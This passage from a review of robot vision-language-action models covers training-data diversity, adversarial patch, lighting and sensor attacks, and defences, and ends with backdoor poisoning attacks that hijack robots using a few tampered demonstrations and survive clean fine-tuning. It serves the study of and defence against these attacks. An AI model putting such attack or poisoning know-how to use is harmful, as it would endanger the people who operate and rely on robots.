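where y is the gap to a perfect score and x is the number of demonstrations. To halve y, x has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.08), or 2^12.5, which is roughly 5,800. If the trend held, raising the score from 0.58 to 0.79 would take about 5.8 billion demonstrations.

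The factor of 5,800 is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The exponent is rounded to −0.08, and the unrounded value could give a factor anywhere from about 3,500 to 10,300. The curve is also fitted to only four points, and one of them is the model without pre-training, for which x should be zero. A power law cannot include zero, so Shi and colleagues used the number of fine-tuning demonstrations instead. Refitting the curve to the other three points gives an exponent of about −0.10 and a factor of about 1,000.

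On either fit, adding more data from the same mixture is a very inefficient way to close the gap. This helps explain why removing differences in operators' speed could match the effect of 2.5 times as much data. Lin and colleagues' mouse task implies a fourfold increase. The contrast fits their finding that new places help more than repeated recordings, but the two studies used different robots, models and tasks, so the ratio between the factors means little.

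A variety of robots may be less important than a variety of scenes. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of RDT, a model for two-armed robots, one trained on the many types of robot in Open X-Embodiment and the other on the single type in AgiBot World. After fine-tuning on the Cobot Magic robot with 100 demonstrations per task, the single-robot version had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the other. It did better on four of the five tasks but worse at folding shorts. The experiment shows that a model can do without many robot types, but it doesn't show that variety in robots is harmful, because the two datasets also differ in how consistently operators recorded them.

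### Training across a hundred homes

The experiments in *π0.5* (2025) came closer to domestic use. The researchers trained mobile robots on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, and set the length of training so that each model was trained on the same number of distinct samples. They tested the models in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

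Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control model trained on recordings from the test homes. For these tasks, recordings from enough other homes could therefore replace recordings from the home where the robot would work. This is strong evidence that diversity protects against natural change, because the usual alternative is to collect new data for every customer.

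The result depended on the rest of the training data. Models trained only on the mobile robots' recordings from the 104 locations, or only on recordings from the test homes, did significantly worse. In separate tests, removing data from other robots, whether from many homes or from laboratories, also hurt performance. Removing web images and text made no significant difference to the household tasks. However, it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of object that the robot data lacked, so part of a robot's semantic coverage can come from outside its demonstrations.

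*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) extends this approach to more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings from homes, businesses, industrial sites, offices and outdoor spaces. In a scaling test on about 20,000 of those hours, models trained on more of the data predicted unseen movements more accurately. Models with stronger pre-training also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar places. The test varied the hours of data without separately controlling the number of places, so it cannot separate the effect of volume from that of diversity. The real-robot trials are more important evidence than the prediction results, because Lin and colleagues found that errors in predicting recorded movements often did not correspond to real performance.

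### A shared object that connects two cameras

Recording demonstrations in more places makes a policy less likely to rely on any one background. The mutual-information account also predicts that a few well-chosen recordings can stop a policy from relying on a shortcut, and Xing and colleagues tested this prediction on a real robot arm.

They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of 20 demonstrations. In one set, filmed by a camera on the left, the robot always put a tissue bag on a plate. In the other, filmed from the right, it always moved a snack bag. Both bags were on the table every time, so the robot was meant to use the instruction to choose between them, but it could also choose correctly from the camera's position alone. The researchers then swapped the pairings, for example by asking for the snack bag while using the left camera.

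| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views from the opposite camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Recordings of the third object connected the two sets by showing the same instruction and movement from both camera positions, so camera position no longer determined the task. The robot then followed instructions for the original bags too, though still no recording from the left camera position showed anyone moving the snack bag.

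Each success rate appears to come from 20 trials, ten for each swapped pairing, which would mean 4 successes with the original data, 15 with the third object and 11 with synthetic views. The rise from 4 to 15 is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between 15 and 11 is not. The experiment also had no comparison that added the same number of recordings without sharing an object between cameras, so some of the improvement could have come from having more data or a third instruction. The prediction that sharing matters more than the amount of data therefore still lacks a direct test on a real robot.

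### Editing images to fill the gaps

Xing and colleagues generated the synthetic views with ZeroNVS, a model that takes one image of a scene and produces a view from another camera position. They made a right-hand version of every left-hand image and vice versa. They could keep the recorded movements because the camera's position doesn't affect how the arm moves. The method needs no operator, but the researchers had to know which view was missing, and generated images can contain errors that a real camera would not produce.

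Object swapping, which Xing and colleagues also tried in simulation, instead breaks a link between objects and scenes. Software pastes a different object in the target's place and puts the original elsewhere as a distraction.

In the demonstrations for the real-robot test, a banana appeared only with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only with the right camera and a bare table. Swapping the two objects in the recordings reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25, a larger improvement than in simulation. Xing and colleagues did not measure task success for object swapping because their simplified editing was too imprecise. Pasting a watermelon over a banana also leaves the operator's movement unchanged, so the edited recording may show the robot where to reach but not how to grip the watermelon.

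### Predicting which recordings will help

A laboratory that can afford only another hundred demonstrations has to decide what to vary. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the benefit of each option before anyone records it. They start with demonstrations that each vary one factor, such as lighting or table height. They then train several policies, each with a different number of the demonstrations for one factor or pair of factors, and test them in new conditions. The results give a curve:

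success ≈ 1 − a(n + m)^b

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the chosen factors, m is the number of all the others, and a and b are fitted values, with b negative. Extending each curve shows which factors should give the largest gain for the available budget.

On real robots, this method beat rival ways of collecting data by up to 26%. In one task, a fine-tuned π0 had to put a computer mouse in a drawer. Devoting all 100 extra demonstrations to table texture and lighting, the most promising pair of factors, gave 66.7% success, while spreading them over all the pairs gave 33.3%. However, spreading demonstrations worked better in a simulated pick-and-place task where every factor mattered about equally.

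Adding visual variation to the demonstrations helped π0 most in all three real tasks, while adding more variation in the positions of objects and the robot helped little. In simulation, though, changing the robot's starting position was among the changes that hurt π0 most. Zha and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because their initial recordings already covered positions well. A laboratory's priorities therefore depend on what its own data already contains, and it cannot take them from a published list of weaknesses.

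Testing takes the most effort, at roughly 10 to 20 robot trials for each policy and factor. A less demanding version worked nearly as well by replacing the trials with a measure of how similar the policy's internal features are for training images and for images of the test conditions.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid even photographing the new conditions. Red teaming normally means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Their method starts with ordinary images from the robot's cameras and asks an image-editing model to add, say, blue light or a person beside the table. It then measures how far each edited image lies from the training images in the policy's internal features, and flags those beyond a threshold:

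predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula matches the policy's actual success rate in ordinary conditions. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags about 35% of unedited images. If the same threshold flags 80% of the blue-lit images, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

More than 500 trials tested the predictions, covering two policies and 12 changed conditions. The average prediction error was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. Some effects were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

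The researchers then recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under colours of light and background that they had not recorded.

These multiples partly reflect low starting points, since a rise from 10% to 50% counts as fivefold. The experiment had no comparison policy trained on 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it shows that the new data helped but not how much the targeting contributed. The method can detect only what is visible on camera, so it would have missed the recycling bin's hidden weight, which made sliding unreliable in the Cupid experiment.

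### Disturbing the scene during a demonstration

While the methods so far change the conditions before a demonstration begins, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, changed them during the demonstration. An operator controlled the robot as it picked up fruit and put it on a plate. A second person moved the fruit when the gripper came within about 15 centimetres of it, moved the plate, or changed the instruction after the grasp. The operator had to adjust, and sometimes retry after a failed grasp.

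The recordings therefore show good corrections in awkward situations, and such data is useful according to the theory of compounding errors. Adding random disturbances to the robot's commands has a similar aim, but in these recordings the disturbance comes from the scene.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on either 80 disturbed demonstrations or 120 ordinary ones. The ordinary set had slightly fewer frames because its demonstrations were shorter.

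| Test | Ordinary data | Disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table height, fruit near the centre | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Standard table height, fruit anywhere in reach | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Most difficult table height, all positions | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Someone moves the fruit or the plate | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| One camera blacked out | 0.00 | 0.55 |

A policy trained on about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 0.65 across tests with still and moving objects, while the policy trained on all the ordinary data averaged 0.24.

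A weak comparison explains much of the size of these differences. The ordinary demonstrations kept the fruit near the centre of the table at a single height, while the disturbed ones varied both. The policy trained on the ordinary set failed completely with fruit towards the edge, which is unsurprising because it had never been shown fruit there. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of corrections from the benefit of more varied starting positions and table heights. A fairer comparison would vary these in both sets and disturb the scene in only one.

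The blackout result is the most informative about robustness, because the second person did not black out any cameras during recording. Huang and colleagues suggest that the disturbed data showed the fruit from more angles and more often partly hidden, so the policy could make better use of the remaining cameras.

Recording and labelling took about 73 minutes for the disturbed set and 70 for the ordinary one. The disturbed set also required up to 53 minutes of work from a second person, although that job needs less skill. The method may also need a large model. When the height changed, a smaller policy trained on disturbed data moved back and forth while trying to grasp. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's limited capacity.

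### Trial counts and human scoring

Real-robot trials are slow, so most comparisons use few of them.

| Study | Trials for each policy | What the testers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 40 | Up to three points for each step |
| Shi and colleagues | 10 for each task and condition, 120 in all | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each action |
| *π0.5* | 10 for each task | Approximate share of steps completed |
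| Xing and colleagues | 10 for each condition | Success, and a shortcut score from video |
| Zha and colleagues | About 15 | Task success |
| Majumdar and colleagues | At least 20 for each condition | Task success |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 for each task | Task success |

Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Even ten out of ten does not rule out a true rate of 75%. Ten trials can reveal a jump in success rate from 0 to 1, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, but not a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points. Small numbers of trials remain common. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which proposes a new way to pre-train VLAs, also calculates its real-robot success rates from ten trials.

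Pooling several tasks gives steadier averages, but it does not show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the same model again. Lin and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of places and recordings. Their evidence is still convincing because the scores rise fairly steadily across dozens of policies, support that a single comparison between two policies lacks.

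Partial credit gives more information per trial but relies on the tester's judgement. Lin and colleagues reduced the scope for bias by testing several policies together, choosing at random which one to run next, and starting each from the same arrangement of objects. Xing and colleagues' shortcut score is more subjective. Their procedure includes written criteria but no check that different people give the same score. The success rates in the shared-object trial are therefore more reliable than the shortcut scores, which are the only measure in the object-swapping trial.

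### Adversaries in name only

None of these experiments included an attacker trying to defeat the finished policy, despite the use of terms such as "adversarial" and "red teaming". In Huang and colleagues' work, the second person cooperated with the operator, making the task harder in ways the operator could still overcome. At test time, an evaluator moved objects and changed instructions much as the second person had during training, but did not search for the movement most likely to cause a failure.

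Majumdar and colleagues looked for weaknesses, but only among 12 everyday conditions they had listed in advance. An attacker with access to the policy's internal features could use the same ranking to decide what to change in the room, and changing the height of a table takes no technical skill. Retraining the policy on demonstrations recorded at the new height would remove that option, but the attacker could run the search again on the new policy. Majumdar and colleagues ran a single round and left repeated searches to future work.

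## Tests against attacks on a running robot

Training on varied demonstrations can help a robot work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Researchers could test whether it also makes the robot harder to attack by training one copy of a model on narrow clean demonstrations and another on diverse clean demonstrations, then optimising attacks against each. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from training on perturbed data, which alters existing recordings instead of collecting new ones.

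### The missing comparison

The materials for a direct test already exist. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT with and without their varied demonstrations, and Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, released code for optimising adversarial patches against that model. A fair test would use training sets of equal size, a patch optimised separately for each version of the model, and a random patch of the same size to show how much harm comes from covering part of the image.

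Comparing published models cannot replace this test. Xu and colleagues attacked three of them in LIBERO with patches covering about 5% of each camera image. Average success fell from 75% to zero for OpenVLA, from 97% to 35% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 85% to 54% for π0. They suggest that π0 did best because its pre-training included wrist-camera images, which made its visual data more diverse. They did not test this explanation, and π0 also differs from OpenVLA in its language model, number of cameras and how it produces movements.

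Any of these differences could affect the result. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) compared π0 with π0-Fast, which uses the same vision-language model but encodes actions differently. π0 scored 5.1 points higher under that paper's set of disturbances, whereas π0-Fast scored about 50 points higher in Fei and colleagues' camera tests.

A model's apparent robustness also depends on the attack. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) optimised patches on one LIBERO suite and tested them on all four. π0 succeeded in 92% of trials without a patch, about 82% under the attack devised by Xu and colleagues, and 21% under another attack, which suppresses the model's perception of its own arm.

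*Keep on Going* (2025) found that domain randomisation was not enough to protect humanoid motion policies from attacks that targeted their vulnerable moments, and that adversarial training worked better. However, these policies control a walking robot's body, so the result may not apply to a robot arm attacked with a printed patch.

Guo and colleagues compared π0 with a version trained on disturbed data, using a real robot arm and four kinds of disturbance. The version trained on disturbed data scored 65.6 points higher when both models learned from 25 demonstrations. By 100 demonstrations, π0 had stopped improving and still scored 30 points lower. The experiment varied the number of demonstrations but not their diversity, and it did not include an attacker who optimised against each model.

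### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training has a min-max objective:

min over θ: E [ max over δ in Δ: L(θ; o + δ, a) ]

Here o is a recorded observation, a is the expert's action and δ is an alteration from an allowed set Δ, such as all patches of a certain size. In the inner part, the attacker finds the alteration that maximises the model's loss L. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two, so the attack changes as the model improves. Domain randomisation instead minimises the average loss over random alterations.

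A demonstration recorded in another kitchen adds a new scene and often a new movement. Adversarial training usually keeps the recorded movement and alters only the image. It can teach a policy to ignore a patch beside the cup, but not how to reach a cup in an unfamiliar position. It needs no operator, but it needs enough computation to run an attack throughout training. It may also fail to protect against attacks outside Δ, so a policy trained against patches could still be vulnerable to a spotlight.

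Finding the worst alteration takes a lot of computation, so some methods described as adversarial training draw disturbances from a prepared list or choose them at random. These methods are closer to domain randomisation.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder against patches

Xu and colleagues' defence changes only OpenVLA's image encoder. They kept the original encoder, E₀, as a reference and trained a copy, E, to minimise the average of

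½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

where v is an ordinary camera image. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images close to their original values. The second makes the features of a patched image resemble those of the same image without the patch. An attack algorithm kept changing the patch during training and restarted it from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder encountered many patterns. The method uses images and instructions from the demonstrations but not the recorded movements.

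The table gives OpenVLA's average success across the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Attack used in training | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Earlier attack on the size of action errors | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Earlier attack on the direction of movement | 2.6% | 38.6% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the harm from random patches, but success under optimised patches remained well below normal. Testing with random patches alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect. Training did not include the two earlier attacks, so some protection carried over to unseen patches.

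The averages combine very different results for short and long tasks. Under the attack used in training, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 61% of trials in the Spatial suite but only 9% in the Long suite. Without a patch, it succeeded in 51% of Long trials. Longer tasks contain more steps that the patch can disrupt.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) tested this defence against an adaptive attack on OpenVLA-OFT, with patches in both camera views. In the Long suite, fine-tuning raised success from 10.0% to 85.2% against patches optimised for the undefended model, but success fell to 43.8% against new patches optimised for the fine-tuned model. In the Goal suite, it fell from 96.2% to 85.4%. The defence still helped against the new patches, but its benefit on long tasks was much smaller than against the original ones.

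The fine-tuned model failed almost completely against a different kind of attack. On the original OpenVLA, it succeeded in 60.4% of Goal trials and 27.6% of Long trials under the attack used in training, but in only 2.8% and 1.0% under an attack that disrupts the model's attention (how much weight it gives to each part of the image). Another defence, SARF, achieved 73.0% and 43.2% against the attention attack. Zhang and some of the same colleagues also developed SARF and the attention attack, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

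Protection carried over between tasks much better than between attacks. Zhang and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had changed the encoder's parameters for the Spatial and Object suites. They averaged the two sets of changes, rescaled the average to match the mean size of the two sets, and added it to the encoders for the Goal and Long suites. The resulting models succeeded in 81.2% of Goal trials and 46.6% of Long trials under newly optimised patches, although their training included no attacked images from those suites. Fine-tuning directly on each suite gave 85.4% and 43.8%. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should add new kinds of attack to the training data before adding attacked images from more tasks.

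Printed patches also work on physical robots. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition.

Zhang and colleagues tested π0 on four tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition. The robot's average success rate was 68.0% without an adversarial patch and 20.3% with one. Fine-tuning raised success with a patch to 48.5%, and the transferred parameter changes raised it to 45.8%. The patches had been optimised for the undefended policies, so the robot's success rate would probably be lower against an adaptive attack optimised for the defended ones.

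### Training on lists of disturbances

Attackers can also interfere with a robot's sensors. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using light, sound or electromagnetic interference. They simulated the camera attacks at three strengths, tested four VLAs in LIBERO, and checked the results on a real Franka arm. The microphone attacks either drowned out the user's instruction or added a conflicting one.

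Lu and colleagues' defence trains a model on clean data first and then mixes in some attacked data. They report that this improved robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances without sacrificing performance on clean inputs. They use that term for sensor attacks in general, not ordinary changes such as different lighting, so the result does not establish protection against attacks withheld from training. They also assume the attacker has no knowledge of the VLA, which excludes an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it.

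Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, separate robustness training from ordinary training more sharply. Their first stage introduces disturbed instructions and then disturbed images, increasing the severity in steps. The second stage returns to clean data to restore precision that the first may have reduced. The researchers tested 28 disturbances, 12 to the instructions and 16 to the images, and withheld nine from training.

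The table gives OpenVLA's success rates. "Mixed training" means training on clean and disturbed data together in one stage.

| Disturbance | Ordinary model | Mixed training | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, seen in training | 47.1% | 65.6% | 60.3% | 68.1% |
| Instructions, unseen | 44.9% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Images, seen in training | 47.0% | 51.1% | 45.0% | 51.3% |
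| Images, unseen | 68.6% | 67.4% | 64.8% | 68.6% |

Most of the gain came from the instructions, and some of it extended to unseen disturbances, such as irrelevant descriptions added to the command. For images, two-stage training was barely better than mixed training. The ordinary model scored 70.3% with clean inputs, and the unseen image disturbances lowered that by less than two points, so the test could not have shown much transfer even if the training had produced it. The last row is therefore weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' claim that visual robustness transfers poorly.

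The strength of a disturbance can matter as much as its type. Xie and colleagues compared their method, STRONG-VLA, with one from Guo and colleagues under matched conditions. Both methods trained on image noise, but Guo and colleagues used stronger noise. Under strong noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 60.9% of trials with Guo and colleagues' method and only 1.0% with STRONG-VLA. Under colour changes, it succeeded in 38.1% with Guo and colleagues' method and 69.3% with STRONG-VLA.

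Xie and colleagues ran only ten real-robot trials per condition. When the instruction began with conflicting text, successes rose from zero to ten on one task but only from one to two on the other. On that second task, successes without any disturbance fell from eight to six, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose the disturbances from a list instead of optimising them against the trained model, so none was adaptive.

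### Does visual robustness help elsewhere?

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances: six to the camera images, five to the robot's actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instructions. Actions were the most fragile. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the largest allowed value reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. They attribute this to compounding errors.

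Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, an existing defence that finds image regions the policy is too sensitive to and paints over them. It raised π0's success by an average of 4.0 points under image disturbances and 0.0 points under other disturbances. They conclude that visual robustness does not carry over to other parts of the system.

The BYOVLA result is weak evidence about training data because BYOVLA edits images while the robot is running and leaves the policy unchanged. It therefore had almost no way to help with noisy movements or reworded instructions. A better test would train a policy on more varied images and then disturb its actions and instructions. The result does show that a defence can look successful in image tests without fixing the robot's other weaknesses.

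Guo and colleagues' method teaches the model to produce the same action when a disturbance to its input has not changed the meaning of the scene or instruction. The method also uses an attack algorithm to find the small change to the recorded movement that most increases the model's loss, and includes that changed movement in training. Another algorithm tracks which input disturbances do the most harm and selects them more often.

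Across all 17 disturbances, average success rose by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. These averages do not separate disturbances used in training from unseen ones. They also come from a fixed set of tests, so they do not measure performance against an adaptive attacker.

### Lighting attacks and colour blindness

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka argued in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026) that current VLAs fail under attack mainly because they generalise poorly, rather than because of a special weakness that only a sophisticated attacker could exploit. They tested this on SmolVLA, a small open-source VLA, using a simulated spotlight. They used a search algorithm with no access to the model's internals to look for the colour, brightness, height and beam width that did the most harm, then kept the light constant throughout the test.

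The optimised light reduced success to zero in all three LIBERO suites tested, and in one case pushed the arm 115.5 cm off its normal path. Random lights were almost as harmful. In the Object suite, they cut SmolVLA's success from 89.4% to 7.8%, so optimising the light lowered it by only a further 7.8 percentage points.

The same comparison for the patches of Xu and colleagues gives a different answer. The final column below shows how much of the optimised attack's damage a random version also caused:

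share = (clean success − success under random version) ÷ (clean success − success under optimised version)

| Model and disturbance | Clean | Random version | Optimised version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, spotlight | 76.3% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 80% |
| OpenVLA, patch | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, patch | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% | 19% |
| π0, patch | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% | 15% |

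Poor generalisation therefore explains most of the damage from the spotlight but much less of the damage from patches. *VLAGuard* (2026) supports the claim about patches. Its random patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.2% to 49.5%, while optimised ones raised it to 100%. More varied clean data seems most likely to reduce the damage that random changes also cause. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has tested it by changing the training demonstrations alone.

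Watanabe and colleagues then trained SmolVLA on images with randomly varied hue, colour strength, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In simulation this seemed to solve the problem, as the new model succeeded in 79.4% of Spatial trials under ordinary light and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight.

To find out how the model had become robust, the researchers removed all colour from its camera images. The ordinary model's success rate in the Spatial suite fell from 81.2% to zero, while the new model's hardly changed, at 80.1%, because it had stopped using colour. Its training images had shown red objects as blue or green while the instruction and movement stayed the same, so colour no longer helped to predict the right action. LIBERO tasks seldom require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so the usual success rate had not revealed the loss.

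Watanabe and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on a real robot arm, using two tasks. In the first, the robot put a red ball into a bin. In the second, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. They ran 40 trials of the first task and 80 of the second under each condition, and also tested a revised training method called ChromaGuard.

| SmolVLA training | Single ball, ordinary light | Single ball, spotlight | Two colours, ordinary light | Two colours, spotlight |
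|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With random changes to hue, the robot succeeded in 48.8% of the two-colour trials under ordinary light, about what it would achieve by picking a ball at random. It grasped the wrong colour in 90% of its failures. The defence therefore caused errors in everyday work, without an attacker having to exploit a weakness.

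ChromaGuard keeps hue fixed and varies the other four properties as before. Watanabe and colleagues describe it with a min-max objective, but they approximate the worst case by drawing changes at random because a full search would take too much computation. The training images still include some that are too bright, too dark or nearly grey, but no longer include a red ball turned blue and labelled "red". In a harder test with red and pink objects, the policy succeeded in 82.5% of trials under ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight.

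The evidence that ChromaGuard preserves colour comes mainly from SmolVLA. π0.5 often chose the wrong colour even after training on unaltered images, and succeeded in 47.5% of two-colour trials. With ChromaGuard it succeeded in 51.3%, and every failure involved the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect a problem in π0.5's pre-training. ChromaGuard improved π0.5's success with a single ball under the spotlight from 25.0% to 77.5%.

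Developers who want more varied data should vary only what the robot should ignore, which depends on the task. For example, hue is irrelevant when there is one ball, but the robot needs it to tell two balls apart. Collecting real demonstrations under different lamps avoids some of the risk of removing colour differences the robot needs, because the objects keep their own colours, although a strongly coloured lamp can still make them hard to distinguish.

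Training used only general changes to the images and did not include the spotlight, though the spotlight is closely related to the training data. Watanabe and colleagues list lighting that changes over time and closed-loop adaptive attacks as untested. They also do not describe a separate search for a spotlight that would defeat ChromaGuard, so its success under the tested light may overstate its resistance to a determined attacker.

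### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

Wang and colleagues developed a runtime defence that can protect a policy without retraining it. The robot measures its own joint angles without a camera. Software uses these angles, the arm's dimensions and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the policy's visual features place it. A patch that distorts the model's perception of the robot creates a mismatch. If the mismatch is large enough, the software identifies the image regions responsible and stops the encoder from using them.

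A real robot arm running OpenVLA had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The defence detected the patch in all 20 defended trials and recovered 11 of the 14 successes lost to the attack, or 79%. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with printed patches, encoder fine-tuning recovered 59% of the lost success. These results do not establish that the runtime method is better, because the two experiments used different robots, models, tasks and patches, and 20 trials give only a rough estimate.

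Wang and colleagues' method trains only on clean images, from which it learns what the robot and background normally look like. In simulation, adding it left OpenVLA's average success rate without attacks unchanged at 68%. The method could also still distinguish patches from harmless changes in lighting and background taken from LIBERO-Plus. This matters in a home, where a monitor that flagged sunlight as an attack would keep interfering with the robot's work.

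Wang and colleagues tested several unseen patch attacks and two adaptive ones. In the first adaptive attack, the patch had to leave the robot's visual features mostly intact. In the second, the attacker knew the detection rule and tried to keep the mismatch small. Patches that remained harmful were still detectable, while those that evaded detection did little more damage than random noise. This is stronger evidence than most of the training methods have. However, both adaptive attacks were variants of the same earlier attack, and they were run in simulation on a single LIBERO suite.

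If an attack altered how the policy perceives the cup but not how it perceives the arm, the check would find no mismatch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot defend against such attacks, though they expect these attacks to transfer less easily between tasks.

Other runtime defences have produced much smaller gains. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found an internal feature of the model that became active when a patch was present, and weakened it whenever a detector reported an attack. With a patch appearing ten times during each simulated task, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4% and SmolVLA's from 6.2% to 7.6%. When there was no attack, the defence barely changed π0.5's success rate but reduced SmolVLA's from 41.4% to 36.6%. Horiba and colleagues left tests against unseen attacks and on physical robots to future work.

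## Tests against poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the policy learns the wrong behaviour from altered recordings, whereas an adversarial patch confuses a policy trained on untampered ones. The loss L(θ) measures how well the policy predicts every recorded action, including the attacker's, so a thoroughly poisoned policy scores well on it. Poisoning is the hardest case for defences based on better data because the team relies on the same dataset that the attacker has altered.

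Attackers have many chances to poison training data. Li, Yin and colleagues point out that developers typically fine-tune VLAs on demonstrations from varied and potentially unvetted sources, and that ordinary testing can miss the resulting backdoor.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoor attacks on three VLAs in LIBERO, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. Attacks that only had to make the robot fail or freeze averaged at least 88% success. The paper also introduced BackdoorVLA, which had the harder aim of making the robot complete a whole task chosen by the attacker. It succeeded in 58.4% of simulated trials and 50% of trials on a real arm. Without the trigger, the real arm completed its normal task 60% of the time.

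In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) lowered the poisoned share to 1%, or about five of the 500 demonstrations in a LIBERO suite. The table averages their results over four VLAs and four suites.

| Attack | Normal task succeeds, no trigger | Normal task fails, trigger present | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| GoBA, an earlier attack | 82.4% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
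| BackdoorVLA | 81.5% | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| New attack by Huang and colleagues | 87.4% | 93.4% | 78.2% |

The two earlier attacks used ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. They usually disrupted the robot's intended task but rarely made it finish the attacker's task. In the trials that the researchers broke down by stage, the robot nearly always reached for the trigger object and then failed while lifting, releasing or placing it. A handful of poisoned demonstrations was apparently enough to make the robot start the attacker's task but not complete it.

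The new attack's 78.2% depended on much more access. Huang and colleagues optimised the trigger against the model and controlled its training, which someone who slips recordings into another team's dataset cannot do. But the attack may not need control of training. In one test with OpenVLA-OFT, the attacker's task succeeded in 86.4% of trials with the optimised trigger and controlled training, 68.8% with the optimised trigger and more conventional training, and 20.4% with an unoptimised trigger. An attacker who knows which public model the victim will fine-tune might therefore achieve much of the effect through data alone.

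A failure rate measured only with the trigger present can make the trigger seem more effective than it is. OpenVLA-OFT poisoned with GoBA failed 43.4% of the Long tasks when the trigger was present and 41.8% when it was absent. The poison had mostly made the model worse whether or not the trigger was there, which users would notice.

*State Backdoor* (2026) criticises existing VLA attacks for relying on synthetic poisoned data and on access to the training process. A later experiment by Huang and colleagues partly answers the first objection. They fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm on four tasks, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. With the trigger in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an unpoisoned model. The survey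 *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) also reports that backdoors can carry over from digital training to physical robots.

### Persistence after clean fine-tuning

Many laboratories download a VLA and fine-tune it on their own recordings. This clean training may not erase a backdoor in the downloaded model. If the new recordings never show the trigger, the loss never penalises the triggered behaviour, which can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the model.

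In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) poisoned base models and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as a user would. These are the average success rates in LIBERO after they fine-tuned OpenVLA on clean data.

| Backdoor in the base model | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| BadNet, a simple image-patch attack | 92.9% | 87.6% |
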